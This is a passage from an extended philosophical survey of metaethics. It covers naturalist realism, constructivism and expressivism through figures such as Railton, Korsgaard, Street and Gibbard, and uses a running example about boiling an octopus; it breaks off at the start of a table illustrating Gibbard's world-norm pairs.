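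What is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, not on what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself now. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information because he already has it all, but Lonnie might benefit from some. If he were about to take Lonnie's place, Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not, even though Lonnie craves it.

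These facts about Lonnie's good can explain what happens to him. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie drinks milk and stays listless. Tad did better because his wants matched his interests and Lonnie's did not. Their beliefs about what was good for them could not explain the difference, because Lonnie may have been just as confident as Tad.

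It is less clear what someone who knew *everything* would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Don Loeb's worry that such a person might be suicidally depressed or mad, and so a poor guide to anyone's welfare. Others doubt that a person could be fully informed and still know what it is like to be ignorant. Railton accepts that giving people information can disturb the preferences we want to measure, but he does not think this shows there are no such interests. His account is most convincing in cases like Lonnie's, where a few extra facts would change what the person wants.

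Railton then defines right action by a standard that gives everyone's interests equal weight. This standard can also explain events, since a society that ignores some people's interests may be more prone to revolution. But people who do not care about the standard may have no reason to follow it. Railton uses the example of Hume's Knave, who can admit that his attitude is unjust and still ask why that should matter to him.

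The second cook may be like the Knave. If so, he may know all the facts about the octopus and about wrongness, but he has no desires that sparing the animal would serve. Joyce thinks this is fatal to Railton's view, because a standard that gives some people no reason to obey it is not what we mean by morality. A defender of Railton can answer that most people do have reasons to care about the standard, and that this is enough in practice. On this view, the boiling would still be wrong even if the cook had no reason to stop.

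### The flourishing of a kind of creature

Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse developed an Aristotelian version of naturalism that relies on Peter Geach's observation about the word "good". A brown mouse is a brown animal, but a large mouse is not a large animal, because "large" means large for a mouse. "Good" seems to work like "large". A good tennis player who is also a father need not be a good father.

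On this view, a thing's kind determines what makes it good. An oak with shallow, weak roots is a defective oak, and a wolf that hunts alone is a defective wolf, because wolves live by hunting in packs. These standards can differ from the average, just as human beings have 32 teeth in the relevant sense even though most people have fewer. Foot and Hursthouse think a cruel or cowardly person is defective in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hursthouse lists four ends of human life: staying alive, having offspring, avoiding pain while enjoying what human beings typically enjoy, and keeping the group working well. She adds that human beings characteristically pursue these ends by reasoning.

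But human beings also seem characteristically inclined to fight ideological wars, damage their environment and care mainly about a small circle of family and friends. Neo-Aristotelians reply that a good human being reasons well about how to act, and that someone who reasoned well would not do these things. The account then depends on what reasoning well means. If it means reasoning as a good person would, the account is circular. If it means something else, the standard may no longer come from the human way of life, and Kant may have been right to look for it in reason itself. The simple biological version is clearly naturalistic but seems to count some ugly behaviour as good. The version that appeals to good reasoning avoids this problem, but it is unclear what makes it naturalistic.

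### Does wrongness explain anything?

Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, asks us to imagine turning a corner and seeing children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. An onlooker sees that this is wrong without having to work it out, just as a trained physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Both judgements rely on background beliefs, and Harman is willing to call both observations.

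The physicist's judgment and the onlooker's have different explanations. To explain why the physicist thought there was a proton, it is reasonable to suppose that a proton caused the trail. To explain why the onlooker thought the act was wrong, we need to suppose that the children really were burning a cat and that she has a certain moral sensibility, perhaps from her upbringing. We do not seem to need to assume that burning the cat really was wrong. Even if the children burned it *because* it was wrong, presumably their belief that it was wrong moved them.

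Nicholas Sturgeon's reply, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets it out, starts from the principle that an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact only if the fact would still have occurred had the assumption been false. To apply this test, we ask whether the onlooker would still have thought the children were acting wrongly if they had not been. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) suggests imagining that they were petting the cat instead. She would not have thought that was wrong, so by this test the wrongness is relevant to explaining her belief.

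Sturgeon also argues that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved, and that the movement against slavery in the United States would have grown more slowly if slavery there had been less bad. But moral facts do not pass the test in every case. For example, an onlooker who hates children and assumes they are always up to no good would have condemned them whatever they were doing. In a more favourable case from Sayre-McCord, a woman believes her salary is unjust because others earn more for the same work. If she would drop the belief on learning that they earn the same, she can reasonably think she holds it because her salary is unjust.

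Harman could object that Sturgeon has changed too much, and that we should keep the fire and the cat's agony and take away only the wrongness. The onlooker would then still have condemned the act. Sturgeon accepts this but points out that the physicist is in the same position. If her theory were badly mistaken and vapor trails did not indicate protons, she would still have looked at the trail and thought she saw a proton. Both beliefs therefore pass the test on one reading and fail it on the other.

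It may still seem that the cruelty alone explains the onlooker's belief. A naturalist can reply that if the act's wrongness consists in its cruelty, an explanation that mentions the cruelty already includes the wrongness, just as H2O put out a fire if water did. This seems to me a good reply, but only for someone who already has grounds for accepting that the wrongness consists in the cruelty. An error theorist will say that the onlooker saw cruelty and had been brought up to condemn it. Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, so he shows that Harman has not ruled them out, but not that we need them to explain her belief.

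### Moral Twin Earth

Naturalists who rely on the comparison with water also need to explain how a moral word can refer to a natural property that its users cannot define. Boyd answers that "good" refers to the property that causally regulates our use of the word, even if we have many false beliefs about that property. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in 1991 that moral words do not work this way, using a thought experiment based on one of Hilary Putnam's.

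1. On Putnam's Twin Earth, a different substance, XYZ, fills the rivers and looks and tastes like water. The inhabitants call it "water".
2. Because XYZ regulates their use of the word, their "water" refers to XYZ, while ours refers to H2O. When they say that a glass of XYZ contains "water", they are not disagreeing with us.
3. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "wrong" to blame one another and to guide their actions, as we do, but a different property regulates their use of it. Suppose that harm to welfare regulates our use, while theirs follows the breaking of certain duties, whether or not anyone is harmed.
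4. If Boyd's account of reference is correct, their "wrong" and ours refer to different properties. So if they say that a harmless lie is "wrong" and we say that it is not, both statements can be true, and we are not disagreeing.
5. But it seems obvious that we *are* disagreeing.
6. So moral words do not simply refer to whatever regulates their use.

Boyd's discussion of translation suggests one reply. He thinks we recognise moral words in another language partly by their role in discussions of human goods and harms. If a word had nothing to do with these, we should not translate it as "wrong". This deals with communities whose word has no such role, but two communities could both care about human goods and harms and still use "wrong" for different properties.

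Another reply accepts that the two communities are talking about different things. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a similar case from Sharon Street and notes that neither Boyd nor Timothy Williamson sees it as a threat to realism, because each community would still be talking about facts that do not depend on its beliefs. They are right about that, but Street objects that nothing independent of attitudes would make one community's sense of "good" better than the other's. Most people who want moral facts to be independent of us also want those facts to settle such disputes.

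Some philosophers distrust our intuitions about these imaginary planets. Naturalists could also give up Boyd's account of reference, but they would then need another way to find out which natural facts are moral. Eklund's argument raises much the same problem for non-naturalists.

### Needs, desires and stance-independence

Naturalists who think moral facts concern human needs and desires can still call those facts independent of human minds by distinguishing what a moral standard is about from what makes it true. People need friendship because of what human beings are like, and they would still need it if everyone came to believe that solitude was best. Boyd therefore requires only that the truth of moral statements be largely independent of our moral opinions and theories. Changing our psychology might change what is good for us, just as changing our bodies might change what is healthy,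 but changing our opinions about goodness would not.

Railton is a harder case, because an idealised person's wants seem to count as a stance. He replies that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for Lonnie, rather than Lonnie-Plus's choice. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would choose as he does. Similarly, a perfectly informed physicist would assign the correct probability to a radioactive decay, but her judgement would not determine that probability. Railton therefore calls moral properties "objective, though relational".

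This answer keeps his view realist, but if the choices of Lonnie-Plus only indicate what is good for Lonnie, we still need to explain why those particular facts about Lonnie's body and tastes amount to his good. If they do so because a fully informed Lonnie would endorse them, the view looks much more like constructivism. The improved version of neo-Aristotelianism faces a similar problem if it ends up defining a good human life by what people who reason well would choose.

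### Can human goods cover the octopus?

An octopus has needs, and whether boiling it alive frustrates them is a natural fact. It is harder to explain why those needs should count morally. On Boyd's account, moral goodness is a cluster of *human* goods. Cruelty to octopuses might damage that cluster by weakening people's sympathy, but this is close to Kant's view that cruelty to animals matters because of its effects on people. David Copp's proposal that to be good is to promote social cooperation has a similar problem, since octopuses do not take part in human societies.

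Neo-Aristotelians can say that an octopus flourishes or fails to flourish by the standards of its own kind. This explains what is good for the octopus, but not why a cook should care. They could add that compassion is a human virtue and that a compassionate cook spares the animal for its own sake. This improves on Kant's view, because the cook's reason is the octopus's agony rather than the state of her own character. But people have eaten animals for so long that it is hard to show that compassion for octopuses belongs to a good human life without already assuming that octopus suffering matters.

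Railton's account is the easiest to extend to animals. A fully informed octopus is difficult to imagine, but his theory does not strictly need one, because the animal's constitution and circumstances determine its interests. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his moral standard as giving equal weight to the interests of all *agents*, and an octopus may not be an agent in the relevant sense. A naturalist could widen both this standard and Boyd's cluster to cover every creature that can suffer.

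Human welfare and the welfare of all sentient creatures are both natural properties, so we cannot tell which of them is moral goodness just from the fact that moral facts are natural. Suppose that human welfare regulates one community's use of "wrong", and the welfare of all sentient creatures regulates another's. The first community says that boiling the octopus is not wrong, and the second says that it is. On Boyd's account of reference, both could be right, so the Moral Twin Earth problem could arise between two communities on Earth.

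## Constructivism: moral truth from the standpoint of agents

Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on the standpoint of agents and that there are no moral facts independent of it. The political philosopher John Rawls called his approach constructivism in *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980). He thought that arguments between citizens often reach a stalemate in which each side can accuse the other of being blind to the moral facts, as when two communities disagree about whether it is wrong to boil an octopus. He looked for a way to settle these arguments that did not rely on anyone's claim to see the truth.

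### Objectivity as a practical problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Rawls thought our need for objectivity is practical, because people with different values live under the same laws and have to agree on what to do. He assumed that none of them has privileged access to moral truth, so they need answers they could all reach by reasoning on equal terms.

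Rawls's best-known procedure for finding such answers is the "original position". He imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or untalented, religious or not, so none of them can tailor the principles to their own advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* explains that, on this view, principles are sound *because* we can represent them as the outcome of the procedure. Rawls does not treat people's choice as evidence of some earlier fact about justice.

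But the procedure already contains moral ideas. Rawls keeps people ignorant of their wealth and talents because he thinks of citizens as free and equal, and *Rawls on Construction and Objectivity* (2013) describes the procedure as the link between this conception of persons and the principles of justice. Someone who believes in a caste system could reject this conception and would then have no reason to accept the principles. This matters less if the aim is to settle disputes in a democracy, where most citizens already share the conception.

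Rawls takes some values for granted and constructs principles of justice from them. Scanlon similarly limits his constructivism to right and wrong, and is a realist about reasons. A more ambitious constructivist tries to explain *every* truth about what anyone has reason to do, including why we should value freedom and equality. Only this version competes with realism about all normative truths. Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street both defend it but disagree about how much of morality it can justify.

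### Procedures that track truths and procedures that make them

A jury that follows every rule can still convict an innocent woman, because whether she committed the crime does not depend on the trial. But if voters choose a mayor by the correct procedure, there is no further fact about who won.

Korsgaard (1992) draws a similar contrast in *The Sources of Normativity*. Those she calls substantive realists think good moral reasoning is like a trial because it tracks facts that exist independently of it. She thinks it is more like an election. On her view, which she calls procedural realism, moral questions have right answers because there are correct procedures for answering them.

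Korsgaard's model is the relation between means and ends. If a man sets out to cross a river, he has a reason to look for a bridge or a boat, and hardly anyone thinks we need a special kind of fact to explain this. Following Kant, she says that to will an end, rather than merely wish for it, is to commit oneself to bringing it about, and this involves committing oneself to taking the means. She hopes to derive moral requirements from the nature of the will in much the same way.

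Korsgaard also thinks that realism fails people when they most need an answer. Suppose morality requires a woman to die rather than betray a friend, and she asks whether she really must. A realist can tell her that it is true that she must, or repeat the reasons why morality requires it. Neither helps if she doubts that moral requirements have any authority over her. Korsgaard compares realists to people who argue that something must exist necessarily, since otherwise we could keep asking forever why things exist, and then declare that this thing is God. She thinks realists likewise need something to end the series of "why?" questions, and simply declare that they have found it.

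A realist can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that the friend's life is a better place to stop than a fact about the woman's own will. Korsgaard therefore needs a stopping point that the woman cannot coherently question.

### Korsgaard's argument for the value of humanity

Kant's categorical imperative tells us to act only on principles that we could will to be laws. Korsgaard agrees with Kant that a free will must follow some law, but she points out that following a law does not by itself make someone moral. An egoist's law might cover only her own interests, and even someone who acts on every passing desire treats "do what you want at the moment" as a law. She therefore needs to show that the law must cover everyone, and her argument goes roughly as follows.

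1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. While they are reflecting, they cannot act on the desire unless they endorse it.
2. To endorse some desires and reject others, a person needs a principle that she regards as expressing who she is.
3. So she needs what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. For example, she may think of herself as a psychiatrist, and therefore as someone who keeps her patients' secrets.
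4. She can also step back from any such identity and ask why being a psychiatrist should matter to her.
5. The answer is that she needs some practical identity or other, because without one she would have no reasons and could not act. She has this need because she is a reflective animal, which is what Korsgaard means by her humanity.
6. So her particular identities can give her reasons only if she values her own humanity.
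7. She has to act, so she must value her own humanity.
8. Other people's humanity makes the same claim on her, so she must value theirs too.

The early steps explain why obligations can feel forceful. When people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", they mean that the act would violate an identity they cannot give up. But this explanation seems to fit bad identities equally well. A Mafioso who values himself as a loyal member of his gang may feel bound to kill when his boss tells him to. On Korsgaard's account, he cannot justify this by principles that apply to everyone, so he fails as a rational agent. But she adds in the lectures that moral identity, though more fundamental, does not cancel a person's other identities or always outweigh them. So it is unclear whether the Mafioso is wrong to think that he has an obligation to his boss, or only wrong to think that it should take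 priority.

### Must the source of value be valuable?

Step 6 seems to assume that if one thing has value only because of another, the other must have value too. This is not always true. A medicine may be valuable only because there is a disease for it to cure, but the disease is not valuable. Several critics have similarly objected that humanity could make value possible without having value itself.

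Korsgaard can answer that we treat things as worth pursuing because they matter to us, whereas a disease does not choose its medicine. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she says that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. This answers the medicine example, but it describes only some of our choices well. A father who sits up with a sick child usually thinks that the *child* matters. He need not think that the child matters because he cares, or that his own capacity to care is the source of the child's value.

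Another problem is that agents might have to value something that is not valuable. Perhaps no one can act without valuing their own humanity, but people may also be unable to live without overestimating their abilities, and that would not make their estimates correct. Korsgaard concludes that human beings *are* valuable, and some critics suspect that she tacitly relies on a realist premise. She would reply that to be valuable just is to pass the test of reflection, so no further question remains. But this reply assumes the constructivism she set out to defend, which a realist has no reason to grant at this point.

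### From one's own humanity to everyone's

Korsgaard thinks consistency alone isn't enough to establish step 8. If my humanity makes my ends worth pursuing, consistency may force me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons to pursue yours. But I could still say that you have your reasons and I have mine. Two chess players can each admit that the other has a reason to win without acquiring any reason to help the other do so.

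To close this gap, Korsgaard borrows an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to explain to anyone else. Suppose a man uses "S" for a sensation that he can identify only as the one that makes him want to say "S". Whatever seems to him to be S is S, so he can never misuse the word, and a word that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons resemble meanings. A person who has a reason can fail to act on it, so the reason works like a rule. She argues that if people can bind themselves by a rule, they must be able to bind others in the same way.

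Korsgaard's examples are ordinary. If someone calls your name, you can keep walking, but you will now be ignoring them, and you will probably feel that you owe them an excuse. If a man is tormenting a stranger and she asks how he would like it if someone did that to him, he realises that he would resent it and would think his tormentor obliged to stop. By his own standard, he is obliged to stop too. Korsgaard thinks animals can obligate us in a similar way through their cries.

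These examples show that people often treat one another's needs as reasons without looking for further justification. However, Korsgaard has to show that they *must*, and the comparison with language does not seem to establish this. It shows that others can understand our reasons, but a chess player who understands why her opponent wants to take her queen still has no reason to let him. Korsgaard anticipates the objection that she has merely described a psychological tendency to give in to other people. She answers that the tormentor cannot hear the stranger's words as mere noise, and that in understanding them he acknowledges that the stranger is someone, just as he is. But a torturer who enjoys his victim's pleas also understands them, and does not take them as a reason to stop.

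### Street's Humean constructivism

Street thinks that reflection cannot commit every agent to morality. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) rejects the usual definition of constructivism in terms of procedures. Her central idea is the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values some things. She treats a procedure such as the original position as only a way of working out what follows from such a standpoint. In her version, which she calls Humean after David Hume, what an agent has reason to do is what follows, logically or as a means to an end, from that agent's own evaluative attitudes and the non-moral facts.

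People can still be wrong about their reasons. Suppose the second cook, who knows the octopus is in agony but sees no reason not to boil it, refuses to let anyone kick his dog because he thinks suffering always counts against an act. Then he does have a reason not to boil the octopus, because it follows from a value he already holds. But if he objects only because it is *his* dog, and nothing else he values counts against the boiling, then on Street's view he has no reason to stop, and more reflection will not give him one.

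Korsgaard would say that any agent who reflected far enough would find a reason to stop. Street replies that the content of our reasons depends on our "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points", and that agents with different starting points may never agree. Critics add that one person's starting points can also contradict each other. Street may then have to say that the person has no reason to choose one option over another, which seems implausible when one of them is clearly terrible.

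### The ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard devised the standard test case for such views. He imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims solely to maximise the suffering of others. This Caligula has all the facts, makes no errors in logic and chooses effective means to his end. He has no other values that conflict with torture.

Street accepts that such a person is possible, and that he would have reason to torture people for fun. Most readers will find this hard to believe, but she gives several reasons for accepting it.

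The first is that she thinks the alternatives fail. She rejects realism, partly because of her argument about the evolution of our values, and she thinks Kantian attempts to derive morality from agency do not work. If she is right about both, nothing is left that could make Caligula mistaken. This argument depends on her case against the alternatives, and someone who is surer that Caligula is mistaken than that realism is false could conclude instead that she is wrong about at least one of them.

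Street also argues that values can be contingent and still have a hold on us. A woman may know that she would have loved someone else if she had never met her husband, but this does not make her love him less. Street thinks we can view our moral commitments in the same way. Michael Bratman objects that the comparison confuses love's motivating force with its authority. The woman's love may move her as strongly as ever after she has reflected on its origins, but that does not settle whether she *ought* to act on it, which is the question about morality.

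On Street's view, we have reason to stop Caligula because we value his victims' lives, and the coherence of his values gives us no reason to hesitate. Realism would not make him easier to stop, since he could hear that torture violates an independent moral fact and carry on. Street does, however, give up the claim that Caligula is making a mistake.

Korsgaard, a Kantian, holds that Caligula values his own ends, so he must value humanity, and is therefore mistaken by his own standards even if he never realises it. This reply depends on steps 6 and 8 of her argument. Stephen Engstrom, also a Kantian, allows that we can conceive of a coherent Caligula but thinks that general facts about moral sensibility, and about how much people depend on one another, rule him out. That may be true of human beings in general, but a well-protected emperor depends on others less than most people do. James Lenman,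 who is closer to Hume, thinks the problem with Caligula is political, since he has left the community in which people work out together how to live.

In later work, Street looks for something that every agent would have reason to accept. Drawing on Buddhism, she suggests that all agents face the problem of attachment and loss, and that the best solution may be to identify with a "standpoint of pure awareness" that no loss can threaten. The result would be an ethics of compassion without the concepts of right, wrong and obligation. If every agent faces this problem and compassion solves it, then even Caligula has a reason to change. But it is hard to see why a standpoint so detached from his own concerns should give him any reason to act.

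### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's later work relies on standards that belong to a thing's nature. A house is a shelter, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad one, and we don't need an outside standard to say so. She argues that agents likewise must meet certain standards to be agents at all, including the categorical imperative. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism.

One problem with Korsgaard's view is that it seems to make wrongdoing impossible. If anyone who breaks the rules of agency is not an agent, a murderer has not really acted. Korsgaard answers that agents need only try to follow the rules, even if they do it badly, just as a leaky house is still a house.

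David Enoch raised a different objection in 2006. Someone who accepts that agents must follow the categorical imperative can still ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being that also moves about, forms plans and gets things done but lacks the aims that Korsgaard attributes to agents. If told that she would not then be performing actions, she can reply that she is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Answering her seems to require a reason to be an agent that does not itself come from the rules of agency.

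Defenders of constitutivism reply that agency is not optional. A person can stop playing chess and then look for reasons to start again, but she cannot do the same with agency, because looking for reasons is itself something that agents do. David Velleman and others conclude that she needs no reason to be an agent.

Enoch replies that an activity can be inescapable without its rules giving anyone reasons. If a prisoner's guards force him to play chess every day, he may still have no reason to try to win. Defenders answer that the prisoner can ask whether to try because he has concerns outside the game, whereas no one has a standpoint outside agency from which to ask whether to care about its rules. This is a fair reply if "agency" means only having aims and responding to reasons. But Caligula is an agent in that sense, and the woman who asks Enoch's question may be one too. If "agency" includes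 a commitment to humanity, it could support morality, but it would then be much easier to see how someone could do without agency. Luca Ferrero, who defends the appeal to inescapability, accepts that it works best as a defence and cannot support a robust morality by itself.

### Too much in or too little out

Constructivists face a version of this difficulty wherever they begin. Russ Shafer-Landau states it as a dilemma modelled on the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*. If nothing constrains the agents whose standpoint determines moral truth, their conclusions are arbitrary, and they might approve of torture. If we require them to be fair or to respect one another, their conclusions will look more like morality, but we will have assumed rather than constructed the moral importance of fairness and respect.

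Rawls's original position yields definite principles of justice because he builds freedom and equality into it. Street assumes little more than coherence, and so accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula could have reason to torture people for fun. Korsgaard tries to derive the value of humanity from agency alone, but her argument is weakest at the step that introduces moral content.

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, begins with the fact that many limited and vulnerable beings depend on one another, and no instinct or providence coordinates them. She argues that they can reason together only on principles that all of them could follow. A principle that permitted people to destroy or undermine one another's agency would fail this test, because the victims could not follow it. She thinks this rules out injury, coercion and deception. Her account therefore yields more moral conclusions than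 Street's, though it starts from fewer assumptions than Rawls's. However, a powerful group could reason only among themselves, and O'Neill needs to explain why excluding everyone else would be a failure of reason as well as unjust.

O'Neill accepts that her defence of reason is circular, and argues that any such defence must be. If the standards of practical reasoning are the most basic ones we have, we can defend them only by using them or by appealing to something less basic. This argument is persuasive for consistency, which even a critic has to rely on, but less so for equal respect, because Caligula can reason without it.

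Realists also assume without justification that certain facts simply are reasons, so the dilemma does not show that they are better off. But a realist is entitled to say that some values do not depend on any standpoint, whereas a constructivist about all normative truths has promised to explain those values too.

### Realism, anti-realism or neither

Korsgaard and Street do not believe in stance-independent moral facts, so they are realists at most in Sayre-McCord's weaker sense. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) say constructivists hold that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true, but note that others have argued that constructivism is a form of realism. David Copp, who bases moral truth on the rules it would be rational for a society to choose, calls his view both constructivist and realist, while Street considers hers anti-realist.

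Rawls and O'Neill present constructivism as a third option, while Korsgaard rejects the choice between realism and anti-realism for a more radical reason. She thinks both sides assume that moral concepts could only yield truths by representing something in the world. In her view, a concept such as justice names the practical problem of how to share the benefits of cooperation, and a theory of justice proposes a solution, which can be correct without representing anything. Mark LeBar suggests in *Aristotelian Constructivism* that she later dropped the label "procedural realism", and that her considered view concerns which comes first, the moral truths or the practical reasoning that arrives at them. That question also seems the clearest way to distinguish her view from Shafer-Landau's or Enoch's.

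Other critics doubt that constructivism belongs in metaethics at all. David Brink, a realist, writes in *Rawlsian constructivism* that it is hard to tell whether Rawls's lectures challenge moral realism at all. A theory that tells us which principles to accept may leave open what the word "wrong" means and what kind of thought someone has when she calls an act wrong. Schwartz and Velasco try to answer these questions by proposing that moral claims are true if idealised agents would endorse them through practical reasoning. Lenman instead treats constructivism as an account of how to justify moral claims, and uses expressivism to explain what people are doing when they make them.

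## Expressivism: moral claims as expressions of attitude

The second cook knows the octopus is in agony and boils it anyway. According to expressivists, someone who objects has an attitude or plan opposed to the boiling, and "boiling the octopus is wrong" gets its meaning from expressing this state of mind, not from describing a fact. They do not think the cook has missed a moral fact, and they do not expect to find an error in his reasoning.

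### From exclamations to plans

Ayer, who compared moral claims to exclamations, was a logical positivist. He held that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or if experience could count for or against it. He thought moral claims failed both tests, so he concluded that they express feelings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, C. L. Stevenson reached a similar view in the 1930s by observing that people use moral claims more to influence one another than to inform.

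Stevenson also saw why moral claims could not simply be reports of attitudes. Suppose "boiling octopuses is wrong" meant "I disapprove of boiling octopuses". If one cook said it was wrong and another said it was not, each would be describing her own attitude, and both could be right. If the claim meant that most people disapprove, an opinion poll could settle the question. On Stevenson's view, the first cook expresses her disapproval without reporting it, as a football fan does by booing. The two cooks can therefore disagree without describing themselves, just as a fan who boos disagrees with one who cheers.

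R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that moral claims are prescriptions, a broad class that also includes commands. On his view, moral prescriptions are universal, so someone who calls an act wrong prescribes against every relevantly similar act, including her own. This allows for moral argument, because a person's prescriptions can be inconsistent.

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard turned these ideas into a theory of meaning. They explain what a sentence means by saying what it is to think it. To think that grass is green is to have a belief. For Blackburn, to think that boiling octopuses is wrong is something like disapproving of it. For Gibbard, it is to accept certain norms or, in his later work, to have certain plans. Blackburn's programme, quasi-realism, begins with attitudes alone and tries to show that people may still speak of moral truth, error and objectivity.

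Some problems for realists are easier for expressivists. Horgan and Timmons, who devised Moral Twin Earth, are expressivists. They can say that the two planets disagree because their inhabitants use "wrong" to oppose different acts, whatever properties regulate the word. Expressivists can also explain supervenience, the dependence of moral differences on natural ones. Blackburn says the purpose of moral judgement is to guide our choices among the natural features of things, so someone who condemned the boiling in only one of two identical kitchens would defeat that purpose. His explanation doesn't require a necessary connection between natural facts and a further kind of fact. However, naturalists can explain supervenience too, so it does not favour expressivism over every kind of realism.

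### The argument from motivation

Expressivists' best-known positive argument relies on David Hume's view that beliefs do not move people by themselves. A woman who believes a restaurant serves octopus may go in or stay away, depending on what she wants. Moral judgements seem different, because if she says eating octopus is wrong but has no inclination to avoid it, we may doubt that she means it.

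1. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong is to some extent motivated not to do it.
2. A belief cannot motivate anyone without a separate desire.
3. So a moral judgement is not merely a belief. It is at least partly a desire or something similar.

Realists often reject step 1. The depressed woman who feels no inclination to help her friend seems to be a counterexample, and so does an "amoralist", who knows what is wrong and does not care. Hare suggested that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means only "what other people call wrong". This may be true of some amoralists, but it is implausible for the depressed woman, who may have held the same opinion, in the same sense, before she fell ill.

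Another defence compares moral claims to apologies. A person can apologise without feeling sorry, so perhaps she can also call an act wrong without having the attitude the sentence conventionally expresses. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* points out, we would not say someone *was* sorry if she had no such feeling. The depressed woman can judge silently that she ought to help, and expressivists still have to explain what that judgement is.

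Weakness of will is less of a problem. A man who thinks it is wrong to eat octopus, but orders it anyway and feels guilty, has some motivation to refrain, and step 1 requires only that. His appetite is just stronger. Such cases are a problem only for stronger views, such as Hare's suggestion that anyone who sincerely accepts a command addressed to himself will obey it if he can.

Expressivists can also weaken step 1 to say only that moral judgements motivate rational people, or that they normally motivate people. The depressed woman is then no counterexample, but step 3 no longer follows, because a belief could also come with motivation in normal or rational people. It is also hard to see how irrational people could make the judgement without having the attitude if the judgement simply *is* that attitude.

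The comparison with pain raises a problem for the rest of the argument. Someone who thinks an experience will be painful normally wants to avoid it, yet this thought is surely a belief. A follower of Hume will say that the belief motivates only because the person also wants to avoid pain, as nearly everyone does. But a realist can likewise say that moral beliefs motivate people because most people want to avoid doing wrong. If that desire is common enough, it explains why moral judgements usually motivate and why they sometimes fail to. The argument therefore shows that realists need to explain moral motivation, but not that they are unable to do so.

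### Tormenting the cat

Peter Geach's objection concerns sentences in which nobody is condemning anything. In *Assertion* (Geach 1965), he imagines a father reasoning as follows.

1. If doing something is bad, then it is bad to get your little brother to do it.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The argument is valid. In line 2 the father condemns tormenting the cat, and an expressivist can say that the sentence means what it does because it expresses his disapproval. But in line 1 he claims only that *if* tormenting the cat is bad, then getting your little brother to torment it is bad. He isn't condemning cat-tormenting there, since someone could accept that claim while thinking that tormenting cats is harmless fun. So the meaning of "tormenting the cat is bad" after "if" cannot be the disapproval that it expresses in line 2.

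If the words change their meaning between the two lines, the argument is no better than "Barclays is a bank, banks are the edges of rivers, so Barclays is the edge of a river." Geach concludes that "bad" must mean the same throughout. He credits the German logician Gottlob Frege with the underlying point that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it, so philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem.

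Realists have a simple explanation of why the argument is valid. "Tormenting the cat is bad" describes the same possible fact in both places, and the father asserts only in line 2 that it is a fact.

Hare replied that everyone has to explain how complex sentences get their meaning from their parts. The word "green" keeps its usual meaning in "This is not green", even though the sentence does not say that anything is green, because "not" acts on that meaning in a regular way. Perhaps "not" and "if" act just as regularly on what moral sentences express. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, accepts that this answers Geach's charge that the meaning *must* change. But expressivists still have to say which state of mind each complex sentence expresses, and why those states of mind make the right arguments valid.

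### Blackburn's attitudes to attitudes

In 1984 Blackburn proposed that moral "if" sentences express attitudes towards combinations of other attitudes. On this proposal, someone who says "if tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to torment it is bad" disapproves of people who disapprove of tormenting the cat but not of getting a little brother to do it. If she accepts both premises of the argument but not its conclusion, she is one of those people herself, and Blackburn says she has a "fractured sensibility".

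Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this explanation makes too many arguments valid. Suppose a tyrant can read minds and will kill a hostage unless everyone who disapproves of stealing also disapproves of whistling. Then we might accept both of these premises:

1. Stealing is wrong.
2. It is wrong to disapprove of stealing without also disapproving of whistling.

It does not follow that whistling is wrong. But on Blackburn's account, the second premise expresses the same attitude as "if stealing is wrong, whistling is wrong", and the conclusion would follow from that premise. However, a person who fails to live up to her own standards, like someone who thinks that murder is wrong and murders anyway, has not contradicted herself.

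Blackburn later said that complex moral sentences express commitments. For example, someone who says that either drinking or driving is wrong commits herself to disapproving of at least one. If she then decides that drinking is fine, she must disapprove of driving. This avoids van Roojen's objection because being committed to a combination of attitudes is different from disapproving of people who lack it. But Blackburn still has to explain why it is inconsistent to be committed to both approving and disapproving of the same thing.

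### Gibbard's worlds and norms

Gibbard's solution represents a person's moral and factual opinions together, as a set of pairs. Each pair combines a possible world, which settles all the facts, with a complete system of norms, which settles what to forbid, permit and require. Nobody has opinions about everything, so most people leave many pairs open, and making a judgement means ruling some of them out.

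A small example has two worlds and two norms. In World 1, octopuses feel pain when cooks boil them, and in World 2 they feel nothing. Norm A forbids boiling animals that feel pain and permits boiling those that do not. Norm B permits boiling any animal.

| Pair | "Octopuses feel pain" | "If octopuses feel pain, boiling them is wrong" | "Boiling octopuses is wrong" |
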